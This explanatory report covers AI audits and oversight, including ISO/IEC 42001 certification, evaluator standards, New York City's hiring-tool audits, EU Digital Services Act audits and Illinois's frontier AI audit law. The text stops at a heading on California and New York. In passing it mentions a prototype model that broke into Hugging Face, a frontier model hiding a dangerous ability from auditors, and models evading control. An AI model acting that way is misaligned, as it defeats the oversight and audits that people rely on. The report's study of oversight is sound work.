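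Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different arrangement in *Regulatory Markets*. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would check the private regulators' results and withdraw the licence of any that failed. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods than a government agency would, and private firms can pay enough to attract experts.

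The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would create licensed "Independent Verification Organizations" to check leading AI companies, according to a supportive commentary in Fortune (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, told Nolan (2026) that oversight of AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

A market is weak when companies choose who oversees them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. A government can correct this if it can measure results. For example, it could count how often crisis chatbots fail to give a phone number, and remove a private regulator whose clients do badly. But it cannot wait for a few catastrophes to find out which regulator was too lenient. Licensing alone would probably not be enough,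 because Gujarat's auditors already needed certification under the old system.

Developers have also considered regulating themselves. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed creating a standards body in 2026, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). The talks followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

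An industry body could start quickly, and its members already employ the people who understand the models. But the members could also write rules that suit themselves, or that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. FINRA has safeguards against this. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and a government regulator approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. Without similar laws, a company that disliked one of the AI body's decisions could leave, and Meta might never join.

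All three proposals need experts who do not depend on the companies. Tech Policy Press warns that enforcement will be weak if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the regulated companies. Long waiting periods between jobs reduce conflicts of interest, but they also keep out some of the few people with the right skills. Back-checks are a sensible use of scarce expertise, since a small public team could redo a random sample of each auditor's tests. Auditors would not know which tests the team would repeat, so they would have a reason to do all of them properly.

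## Which standards and good practices guide AI audits?

A team that repeats another auditor's tests needs written rules for judging those tests. Several organisations have published rules for AI audits, but they cover different things. A company can earn a certificate for its processes even if no outsider has tested its chatbot, and an evaluator with excellent working conditions can still choose poor tests.

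| What it covers | Standard and author | Evidence | Who issues a result | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's processes | ISO/IEC 42001, by the standards bodies ISO and IEC | Policies, risk assessments, and records showing that staff follow them | Certification bodies | Several of the largest AI companies hold certificates |
| The certification bodies | ISO/IEC 42006, by ISO and IEC | Auditors' qualifications, impartiality and procedures | National accreditation bodies | Early; India's accreditor has added it to its checklist |
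| Conduct of an audit | ISO 19011, by ISO | None from the company; it advises auditors | Nobody | A common reference for management-system auditors |
| Conduct of an internal audit | AI Auditing Framework, by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) | Suggested questions about governance, management and controls | Nobody; the internal team reports to its own board | Voluntary; uptake unclear |
| Evaluators' working conditions | AEF-1, by the AI Evaluator Forum | A checklist on independence, access and transparency | The evaluators themselves | Voluntary; uptake unclear |
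| Particular systems | Audit criteria, by ForHumanity | Proof that the system meets each yes-or-no rule | Auditors trained in the criteria | Uptake unclear |
| AI agents | AIUC-1, by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Technical tests, with quarterly retesting | Assessors working under the scheme | New |

### Certificates for a company's processes

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard for an AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in it, grouped under nine objectives. The company must assess its AI risks and, if a system could seriously affect people, its impact on them. For the crisis chatbot, the evidence might include a risk assessment that covers suicidal users, the name of the employee responsible for the crisis lines,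 and minutes of meetings about complaints.

Private certification bodies, rather than ISO itself, inspect organizations, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. For example, Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman, an American assessment firm, had certified its management system, and that the ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited Schellman. Certifiers therefore have the kind of outside supervision that auditors of AI models still lack.

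ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006 as a supplement to the general rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1. BSI, Britain's national standards body, said it published the new standard to protect against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so it benefits if customers avoid less established competitors.

According to Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA, the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates now include AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI. This list gives little indication of which products each certificate covers. Microsoft, for instance, announced a certificate for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a page last updated in July, lists its products' security and privacy certifications but not ISO/IEC 42001. A customer who cares about the certificate should ask to see it.

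Nobody seems to have a reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's annual count of certificates, has no figure for the standard. *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025.

### One certification, step by step

The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, sets out the rules the board's assessors check. These rules show what would happen after the chatbot's maker applied for a certificate.

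When a company applies for certification, it tells the certifier which activities the certificate should cover, which processes it outsources, and whether a consultant helped build its management system. The certifier must turn the company down if it has sold the company AI consulting that creates a conflict of interest. The certifier also asks whether the company will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors need that material, the audit cannot begin until the company arranges access.

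The company also prepares a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has adopted. The certifier must make sure the statement covers all significant risks, so the company should not be able to leave out crisis conversations because they are awkward.

In stage 1, the auditors read the company's policies and risk assessments to learn how the system is supposed to work and whether the company is ready for a full audit. For example, they might notice that the procedure for updating crisis lines lists an employee who left last year. The company can correct this before stage 2.

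In stage 2, the auditors check whether staff follow the documented rules. They interview people, watch them work and sample records. Suppose the rules require someone to review every complaint about a crisis reply within a week, and the auditors pick 20 complaints and find that nobody reviewed five of them. They record a "nonconformity", a failure to meet a specific requirement, along with the evidence. They are not allowed to recommend a solution, because they would then be judging their own advice at the next visit.

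**Decision.** People who did not take part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. The company must first correct any major nonconformity, and the certifier must verify the correction. For a minor nonconformity, the company needs only an acceptable plan to correct it. If the certifier cannot verify a major correction within six months after the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage.

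The certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once in each of the next two calendar years, with the first visit no more than 12 months after the certification decision. These visits need not cover the whole system. The auditors look at complaints, internal audits, recent changes, earlier nonconformities and how the company advertises its certificate. In the third year, the company needs a recertification audit before the certificate expires.

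AWS followed this timetable. It announced its certificate for four services (Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe) in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit "with no findings" in November 2025. The result reflects well on AWS's processes, but it does not rule out that a model on Bedrock gave someone a harmful answer that year.

The process has sensible protections, especially the separate decision-makers and the ban on consulting. But the company still chooses the certifier, as factories chose their auditors in Gujarat. It also agrees to visit dates in advance and can object to individual auditors. The certifier can make short-notice visits, for example after a complaint, but the normal cycle has nothing like Gujarat's back-checks.

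### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products as certified. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states more broadly that a management-system certificate does not certify that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

The chatbot could therefore fail the school's test while the company that makes it passes the audit. Suppose the company's target is to give a working crisis line in 80% of crisis conversations. It measures the rate every month, reaches 85%, and discusses the failures at a properly recorded meeting. The auditors may find that the management system works as intended. The school wants 99%, but it could not tell from the certificate that the chatbot falls short.

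The school could ask the certifier whether the certificate is valid and what it covers, but it could not normally read the audit report, which is confidential unless the company agrees to release it.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the European Union's AI Act. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers a certified system to be evidence of due care in a negligence claim.

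### Guides for the people doing the audit

ISO 19011 is a general guide to auditing management systems of any kind. It explains how to plan a series of audits, collect evidence and report findings, and its principles include independence and reliance on evidence. Companies cannot be certified for following it. It affects AI audits mainly through training, since ISO/IEC 42006 calls for auditors to know how to apply it.

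The IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, wrote its AI framework for teams inside a company. The framework covers board governance, AI risk management, and internal audit itself. At the chatbot's maker, an internal auditor could use it to ask who told the board about failed crisis referrals and whether anyone checks the managers' figures. The answers stay inside the company unless the board publishes them.

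### Standards for evaluators and particular systems

Developers can give outside evaluators too little access to a model to reach a sound conclusion. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is a voluntary checklist that evaluators can use to show they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that AEF-1 covers access to systems, data and documents, but does not require access to the development process, the source code or the developers. AEF-1 would therefore suit a test of a finished chatbot better than an investigation like the one at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident.

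Governments have started to write guidance too. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* for third-party evaluators.

These standards and practices don't specify which tests an evaluator should run on a frontier model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry group of leading developers, acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results hard to compare. It also advises assessors to check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a quiz about pathogens might measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon.

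ForHumanity's criteria are more specific. Volunteers help write separate sets for different laws and uses of AI, and ForHumanity trains auditors to apply them. It is unclear how many companies have completed a full audit under the scheme.

AIUC-1 is one of the few product schemes that include repeated technical tests. The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company jointly offer it with a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants review a service company's controls in areas such as security. Quarterly retesting suits AI agents better than annual testing, though a model can change several times in a quarter.

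The German research organisation Fraunhofer has also published an assessment catalogue with detailed criteria for an AI application's technical properties. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* recommends the catalogue to companies that assess their own products. These companies can learn a lot from it, but their customers still have to trust the companies' own reports of the results.

### Testing an assurance framework

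Few of these methods come with evidence that they work. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present a method they designed and tried on two real systems. They use "assurance" to mean a review of both a system's results and the process that produced them, done to improve the system.

An assessor first identifies the people involved, from executives and developers to users and the people the system affects. The assessor interviews them about each stage of the work, starting with the decision to use AI, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then uses a scoring guide to rate the process and the results at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is for cases where the assessor did not get enough access, so a company cannot avoid a bad grade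 by withholding evidence.

Kim and colleagues tried the method in two organisations, each with more than 1,000 employees:

- At a private firm, they interviewed four employees about a tool that labelled business documents. The firm had already stopped using it.
- At a public agency, they interviewed seven people, including three users, about a system to help allocate housing assistance. The agency was still testing it.

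The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model's accuracy would have missed. The firm had built its tool partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had also left gaps in knowledge of both projects. Kim and colleagues concluded that if a company can afford only one review, an early one may be the most valuable.

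They also interviewed six experts from financial companies, a car maker and a non-profit. Most found the method comprehensive and thought professionals could learn it easily. One considered it too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside review.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers ran the pilots themselves and revised the method after the first one. They did not collect data, performance records or documentation, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the assessment of results. The experts judged the method after a ten-minute presentation, without using it. Nobody compared it with another method or checked whether either organisation improved. PwC, an accounting firm that could sell such reviews, helped sponsor the study.

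### What a good report discloses

Even a careful audit is hard to use if the report doesn't explain how the auditors worked. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues propose a short, structured summary to accompany an evaluation's results. They reviewed existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model.

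An audit card has six parts. For the chatbot, they could contain the following:

- **Auditor:** who did the work, their relevant experience, and their business ties to the company.
- **Scope:** the version, filters and languages they tested, and what they left out.
- **Method:** how they wrote and scored the test conversations, how many they held, and how uncertain the result is.
- **Access:** which records, systems and staff they could use, and which requests the company refused.
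- **Integrity of the process:** whether the company saw the tests beforehand or could change the report.
- **Review:** who checked the findings, and how someone can challenge them.

A report should also state the level of assurance and which changes would make its conclusion out of date. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds that evaluators should explain why they designed a test and which contexts its results apply to. Results from a test with adult users, for example, may not apply to pupils.

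Some details should stay secret. The UK AI Security Institute, summarising the Canadian advice, gives as examples data on chemical and biological hazards and methods that defeat a model's safeguards. The chatbot's auditors could publish a few of their test messages and explain how they wrote the rest.

### Who is qualified to audit?

In September 2026, leading AI companies promised in an accord with the White House to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Without these definitions, two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality.

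Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and issued Anthropic's certificate. Her firm would probably gain business if the accord required accredited auditors, but her argument doesn't depend on her motives. She also wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships and accept independent review of their work.

ISO/IEC 42006 gives an example of written qualifications for auditors. According to NABCB, an auditor needs a university-level education, at least four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of audit training, and experience of earlier audits. These requirements are reasonable for checking whether a company reviews its complaints, but one year of AI experience is unlikely to prepare anyone to uncover a dangerous ability that a frontier model is hiding. The requirements might also exclude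 an excellent red-teamer who lacks experience with management systems.

Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither group is qualified to assess everything. An accord could therefore require a team to include both. She also warns that costly requirements could exclude smaller developers.

### Do standards turn audits into box-ticking?

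Critics of standards worry that companies will produce whatever documents the auditor has to see and then stop thinking about safety. Kim and colleagues also worry that their own method could be used for "performative compliance".

*CEDAR-42001* (2026) uses an invented organisation, Meridian, to illustrate how a company could satisfy most of a standard's requirements with fairly weak evidence. About 90% of the entries in Meridian's audit record met the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, but only 34% reached what the paper classes as high assurance. Under other definitions of high assurance, the figure ranged from 22% to 46%. Because Meridian is not real, these figures don't measure how common such gaps are.

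Without a standard, however, a company can look for an auditor whose private checklist is easy to pass, and customers cannot compare the results. A fixed list also helps auditors catch things that people forget, such as naming a replacement when the employee in charge of the crisis lines leaves, but it works badly for failures that its writers did not predict. A sensible standard would therefore be short and public, include requirements about results as well as documents, and leave auditors time to investigate whatever seems wrong.

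Some checks are harder to satisfy with paperwork. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI developers, where AI now writes most of the code. An independent auditor would choose an important piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. This is only a proposal, and staff would no doubt learn to prepare for the questions, but they would have to study their own work to do so.

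## What did the first compulsory algorithm audits achieve?

Companies can ignore a voluntary standard, so some lawmakers have made audits compulsory. Two such laws have been in force long enough to produce results. New York City requires audits of software that screens job applicants, and the European Union requires audits of the largest online platforms and search engines.

### Hiring tools in New York City

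New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to help choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. Such a tool might score résumés or recorded interviews. Since 5 July 2023, employers have needed an independent bias audit of each tool, done less than a year before they use it. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

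The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, comparing men and women, racial or ethnic groups, and combinations such as Hispanic women. A group's **impact ratio** is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

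Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, although American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.60 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, but rejected applicants could still sue under other laws.

When few people apply, a single selection can also change the ratio a lot. If ten women and ten men apply and the tool selects three women and five men, the ratio is again 0.60, but one more woman would raise it to 0.80. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law also lets employers leave out data from particular periods as long as they disclose it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list unreliable data and the impact ratio itself among the problems other cities should consider before writing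 similar laws. Their company sells software for these audits, so they have an interest in the rules, but no obvious reason to exaggerate these faults.

### Few published audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

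The study can't show that 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because an employer needs an audit only if it uses a tool that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly: the tool's output must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor or overrule a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, and they don't have to publish their reasoning.

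The true compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, which nobody outside the companies knows. If 20 did, 18 reports would mean 90% compliance. If 200 did, it would be 9%. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing report doesn't show whether an employer complied with the law or broke it.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also avoid publishing it by deciding that the law did not cover its tool, or by dropping the tool. Dropping a biased tool would be a success for the law, but the public would not see it. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

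In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, concluded in a review of the responsible department that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one possible violation among 32 companies, whereas the Comptroller's staff found 17. These were only potential violations, because the Comptroller's staff also had to rely largely on what employers disclosed.

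Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the review also criticised inconsistent handling of complaints and limited proactive enforcement. These faults make each other worse. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain, so a department that waits for complaints will miss the employers who disclose least. The city has agreed to most of the recommendations.

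### The largest platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act is much clearer about who needs an audit. The European Commission designates each platform or search engine that reaches at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The provider must then hire an independent auditor at least once a year, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains. The audit covers the provider's duties under the Act, including publishing clear terms of service and assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as harm to children or elections.

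Auditors must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", as quoted in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). This is the higher of the two levels of assurance that accountants use. The auditors' opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. For either of the last two, they must recommend specific measures and a timetable. In practice, some auditors have issued disclaimers instead of conclusions.

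| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 16 (84%) | 19 (83%) |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the overall opinions look much worse than the conclusions on individual duties because a platform can meet most of its duties and still get a negative opinion. In 2025, only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion because the European Commission was investigating them on so many points. Two newly designated services, the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had published no report by December 2025.

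The improvement on individual duties is encouraging, but KPMG carries out some of these audits itself, and the 2025 figures include four new services. The percentages also exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, so some of the apparent progress may come from auditors declining to judge the hardest questions.

The audits found specific failures. One duty requires platforms to reply promptly to people who report illegal content and to tell them how to challenge the decision. In 2025, 43% of audit reports gave a negative conclusion on this duty. KPMG also describes platforms that added contact points or more languages partway through the audited year, though this does not prove that the audits caused the changes.

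Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, examined the newest round of reports on 1 December, before all of them were out. Pornhub had again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, publicly rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

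### How the auditors reached their conclusions

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three duties that involve algorithms. One is the duty not to show ads based on profiling to users whom the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors.

The accounting firm EY audited YouTube and reported that it had validated "with reasonable accuracy" how the platform separates minors from adults, but it gave no method or error rate. For Facebook and Instagram, EY treated users' stated ages as reasonably certain, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. The two reports were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the platforms have different users.

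TikTok's auditor, KPMG, was more candid about another duty, to give users control over what a platform recommends to them. KPMG could not get enough evidence about every change to TikTok's recommendation system during the year, so it gave a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues noticed a pattern in which auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence gave negative conclusions, while unsupported claims of success led to positive ones. Platforms therefore benefit from hiring less candid auditors.

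Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users and record how the platform responds, much as Sandvig and colleagues suggested in 2014. An auditor could set up accounts for a teenager and an adult, have both watch the same videos, and compare the advertisements that follow. This would test the system's behaviour instead of the company's description of it. However, they based their criticism on only the public versions of four early reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests.

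Vague duties make the problem worse. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform's paperwork on systemic risks documented its process and linked each risk to a remedy. One vague duty requires platforms to assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended a clearer policy on when to do this, but none said that a particular feature should have been assessed.

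### The auditor that X replaced

FTI's first audit of the social network X was the only one of the 19 to reach negative conclusions on systemic risks. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying they might conflict with the outcome of the Commission's investigation. It then hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold conclusions on duties the Commission is investigating, and BDO followed that advice.

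The auditors justify disclaimers by arguing that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. This is a reasonable ground for caution, but the disclaimers remove independent scrutiny where someone already suspects a problem. X could predict that its new audit firm would stay silent on the points the old one had criticised, although changing auditors is not suspicious in itself and some European rules for financial audits require it.

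### What the Commission did with the audits

In July 2026, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, its largest fine under the Act so far, for not doing enough about unsafe and counterfeit goods (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The marketplace had breached its duties on systemic risk, on which its first auditor had issued a disclaimer.

Temu was fined €200 million in the same year for similar breaches. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2025) cites the Commission's own mystery shopping exercise, in which shoppers were very likely to find illegal products. The exercise measured what customers came across on the site, which most of the audits did not do.

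An audit featured in the case against X, which ended in December 2025 with a €120 million fine for breaching transparency duties. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) includes a section responding to X's argument about the conclusions of its independent audit, so it was X, the losing side, that relied on the audit. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, the Commission did not publish the decision and presumes that its evidence should stay confidential. Audits may therefore have helped the Commission choose what to investigate without outsiders knowing.

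### Comparing the two laws

| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers who decide that their tool falls under the law | Services that the Commission designates |
| Criteria | One formula, no pass mark | Many duties, some of them vague, with a verdict on each |
| Access | Mostly for the auditor and the employer to settle | Platforms must provide relevant data and answer questions |
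| Who pays | Usually the employer or the tool's vendor | The platform |
| Maximum fine | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for later ones | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

The rule on who needs an audit probably explains most of the difference in publication. In 2025, 23 of the 25 services required to undergo an audit published a report, and anyone could identify the two that had not. In New York, nobody can list the employers that failed to publish a required audit. The city could cheaply fix much of this problem by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it considers the tool exempt, why.

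Fines also matter, since a small employer might reasonably fear bad publicity from an audit more than a $500 penalty, while a platform that defies the Commission risks hundreds of millions of euros. But large fines did not make the European audits rigorous, because the fines punish the platform, not a careless auditor.

The clarity of the criteria better explains what the auditors found. European auditors often failed platforms for sending late notices, which they could check against records. On systemic risks, where auditors had no benchmark, only FTI failed a platform in the first round. New York's formula is clear, but no result counts as a failure.

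Stronger access rights helped less than one might expect, since X's auditor still did not receive a document it needed. Who pays the auditor cannot explain the contrast between the two laws, because the auditee or its supplier usually pays under both. It may help explain, though, why X could replace a critical auditor so easily. These explanations are tentative because the laws also differ in the industries they cover and the size of the companies.

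### ChatGPT's first compulsory audit

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It is the first generative AI service to be designated, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The first services were designated in April 2023 and published audit reports at the end of 2024. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first report would appear in spring 2028.

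The scope of the audit is less certain. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, as the part now subject to audits. If the auditor reads the designation narrowly, the audit could exclude a conversation in which a distressed teenager asks for help and ChatGPT doesn't run a search.

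A chatbot can also come under the Act as a feature of a designated platform. IT-Online reports that the Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of its Grok chatbot before adding Grok's functions to the social network. Three first-round auditors had recommended only clearer policies for meeting this duty to assess new features. A smaller company's crisis chatbot would not need an audit under the Act if it had far fewer than 45 million users and was not part of a designated platform.

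## Which new laws and commitments require audits of leading AI developers?

New York City's hiring law and Europe's Digital Services Act cover products that people already use. Legislators have since turned to the companies that train the most capable models. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require yearly outside audits of these companies, and in September six of them promised the White House they would hire auditors.

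### Who needs an audit in Illinois

Illinois's law had support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Computing operations used in later fine-tuning count towards the 10²⁶ threshold.

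The maker of a crisis chatbot that runs on another company's model would not need an audit, no matter how many pupils used the chatbot. A rich developer that found a way to train a very capable model with less computing power would not need one either.

From 2027, every large frontier developer must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Once the audits start, anyone will be able to compare this list with the published audit reports, a check that nobody can make for New York City's employers. A developer could still stay off the list by claiming that its models fall below the threshold, because outsiders cannot easily measure how much computing power a company has used. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, a small sum for a company of this size.

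### What the Illinois auditor checks

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to publish a framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any important change within 30 days. The developer must also report on each new model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The section also prohibits false or misleading statements about these matters.

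This is mostly what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. But the Act does not set the level of risk at which a company must stop. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. This could reveal some weaknesses that a simple checklist would miss.

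Such an audit should answer questions like the one in OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor would have to state whether OpenAI had "substantially complied", describe any important deviation and give the reason for it. The audit could also cover an unreleased model, like the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, if its training exceeded the threshold, because frameworks must address risks from internal use.

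Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, but the auditor need not check whether they met this deadline, because the duty is in a different section. The audit also does not cover the protections for whistleblowers.

The Act also covers only "catastrophic" risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Harm from a chatbot that gave bad advice to hundreds of suicidal users, one at a time, would probably not qualify.

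### Independence and access

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as in financial auditing. The fee may not depend on the results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models.

The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares in the other company would clearly count, but it is less clear whether a large contract for other services would. Accenture, for example, is both Anthropic's evaluator and a major user of its coding tool. The Act also sets no waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, and it does not stop a developer from replacing an auditor who criticises it, as X did in Europe. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which might fill some of these gaps, but few such standards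 exist for frontier AI. The Act also does not specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance.

Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not expressly give auditors the right to run the models or interview staff. A developer could argue that documents are enough, and an auditor who wants to be hired again the next year may not object.

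### Publication, penalties and dates

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state. The report must describe the auditor's methods, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest, so it will contain much of what an audit card would. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

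State officials may see no more of the report than the public does. The Act lets them request access to it "with redactions", but another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests legislators expected them to have one. If officials see only the redacted version, they will struggle to tell whether the developer has hidden a bad finding by calling it a trade secret.

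Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be penalized for skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document or breaking its own framework. The maximum first penalty equals the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost, and is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company covered. A company would probably worry more about losing customers. The Act sets no penalty for auditors who do careless work.

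Law firms describe the starting dates slightly differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the disclosure statement and the whistleblower duties as starting on 1 January 2027, and the framework and the audit as starting a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* mentions only that "certain obligations", including the audit, do not start until 2028. The Act sets no later date for reports on new models or reports of safety incidents, so these should also start in 2027.

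The Act requires large frontier developers to "annually retain" an auditor from 2028 but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports might not appear until late 2028 or even 2029. A company that first qualifies as one of these developers after 2027 has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

### California and New York

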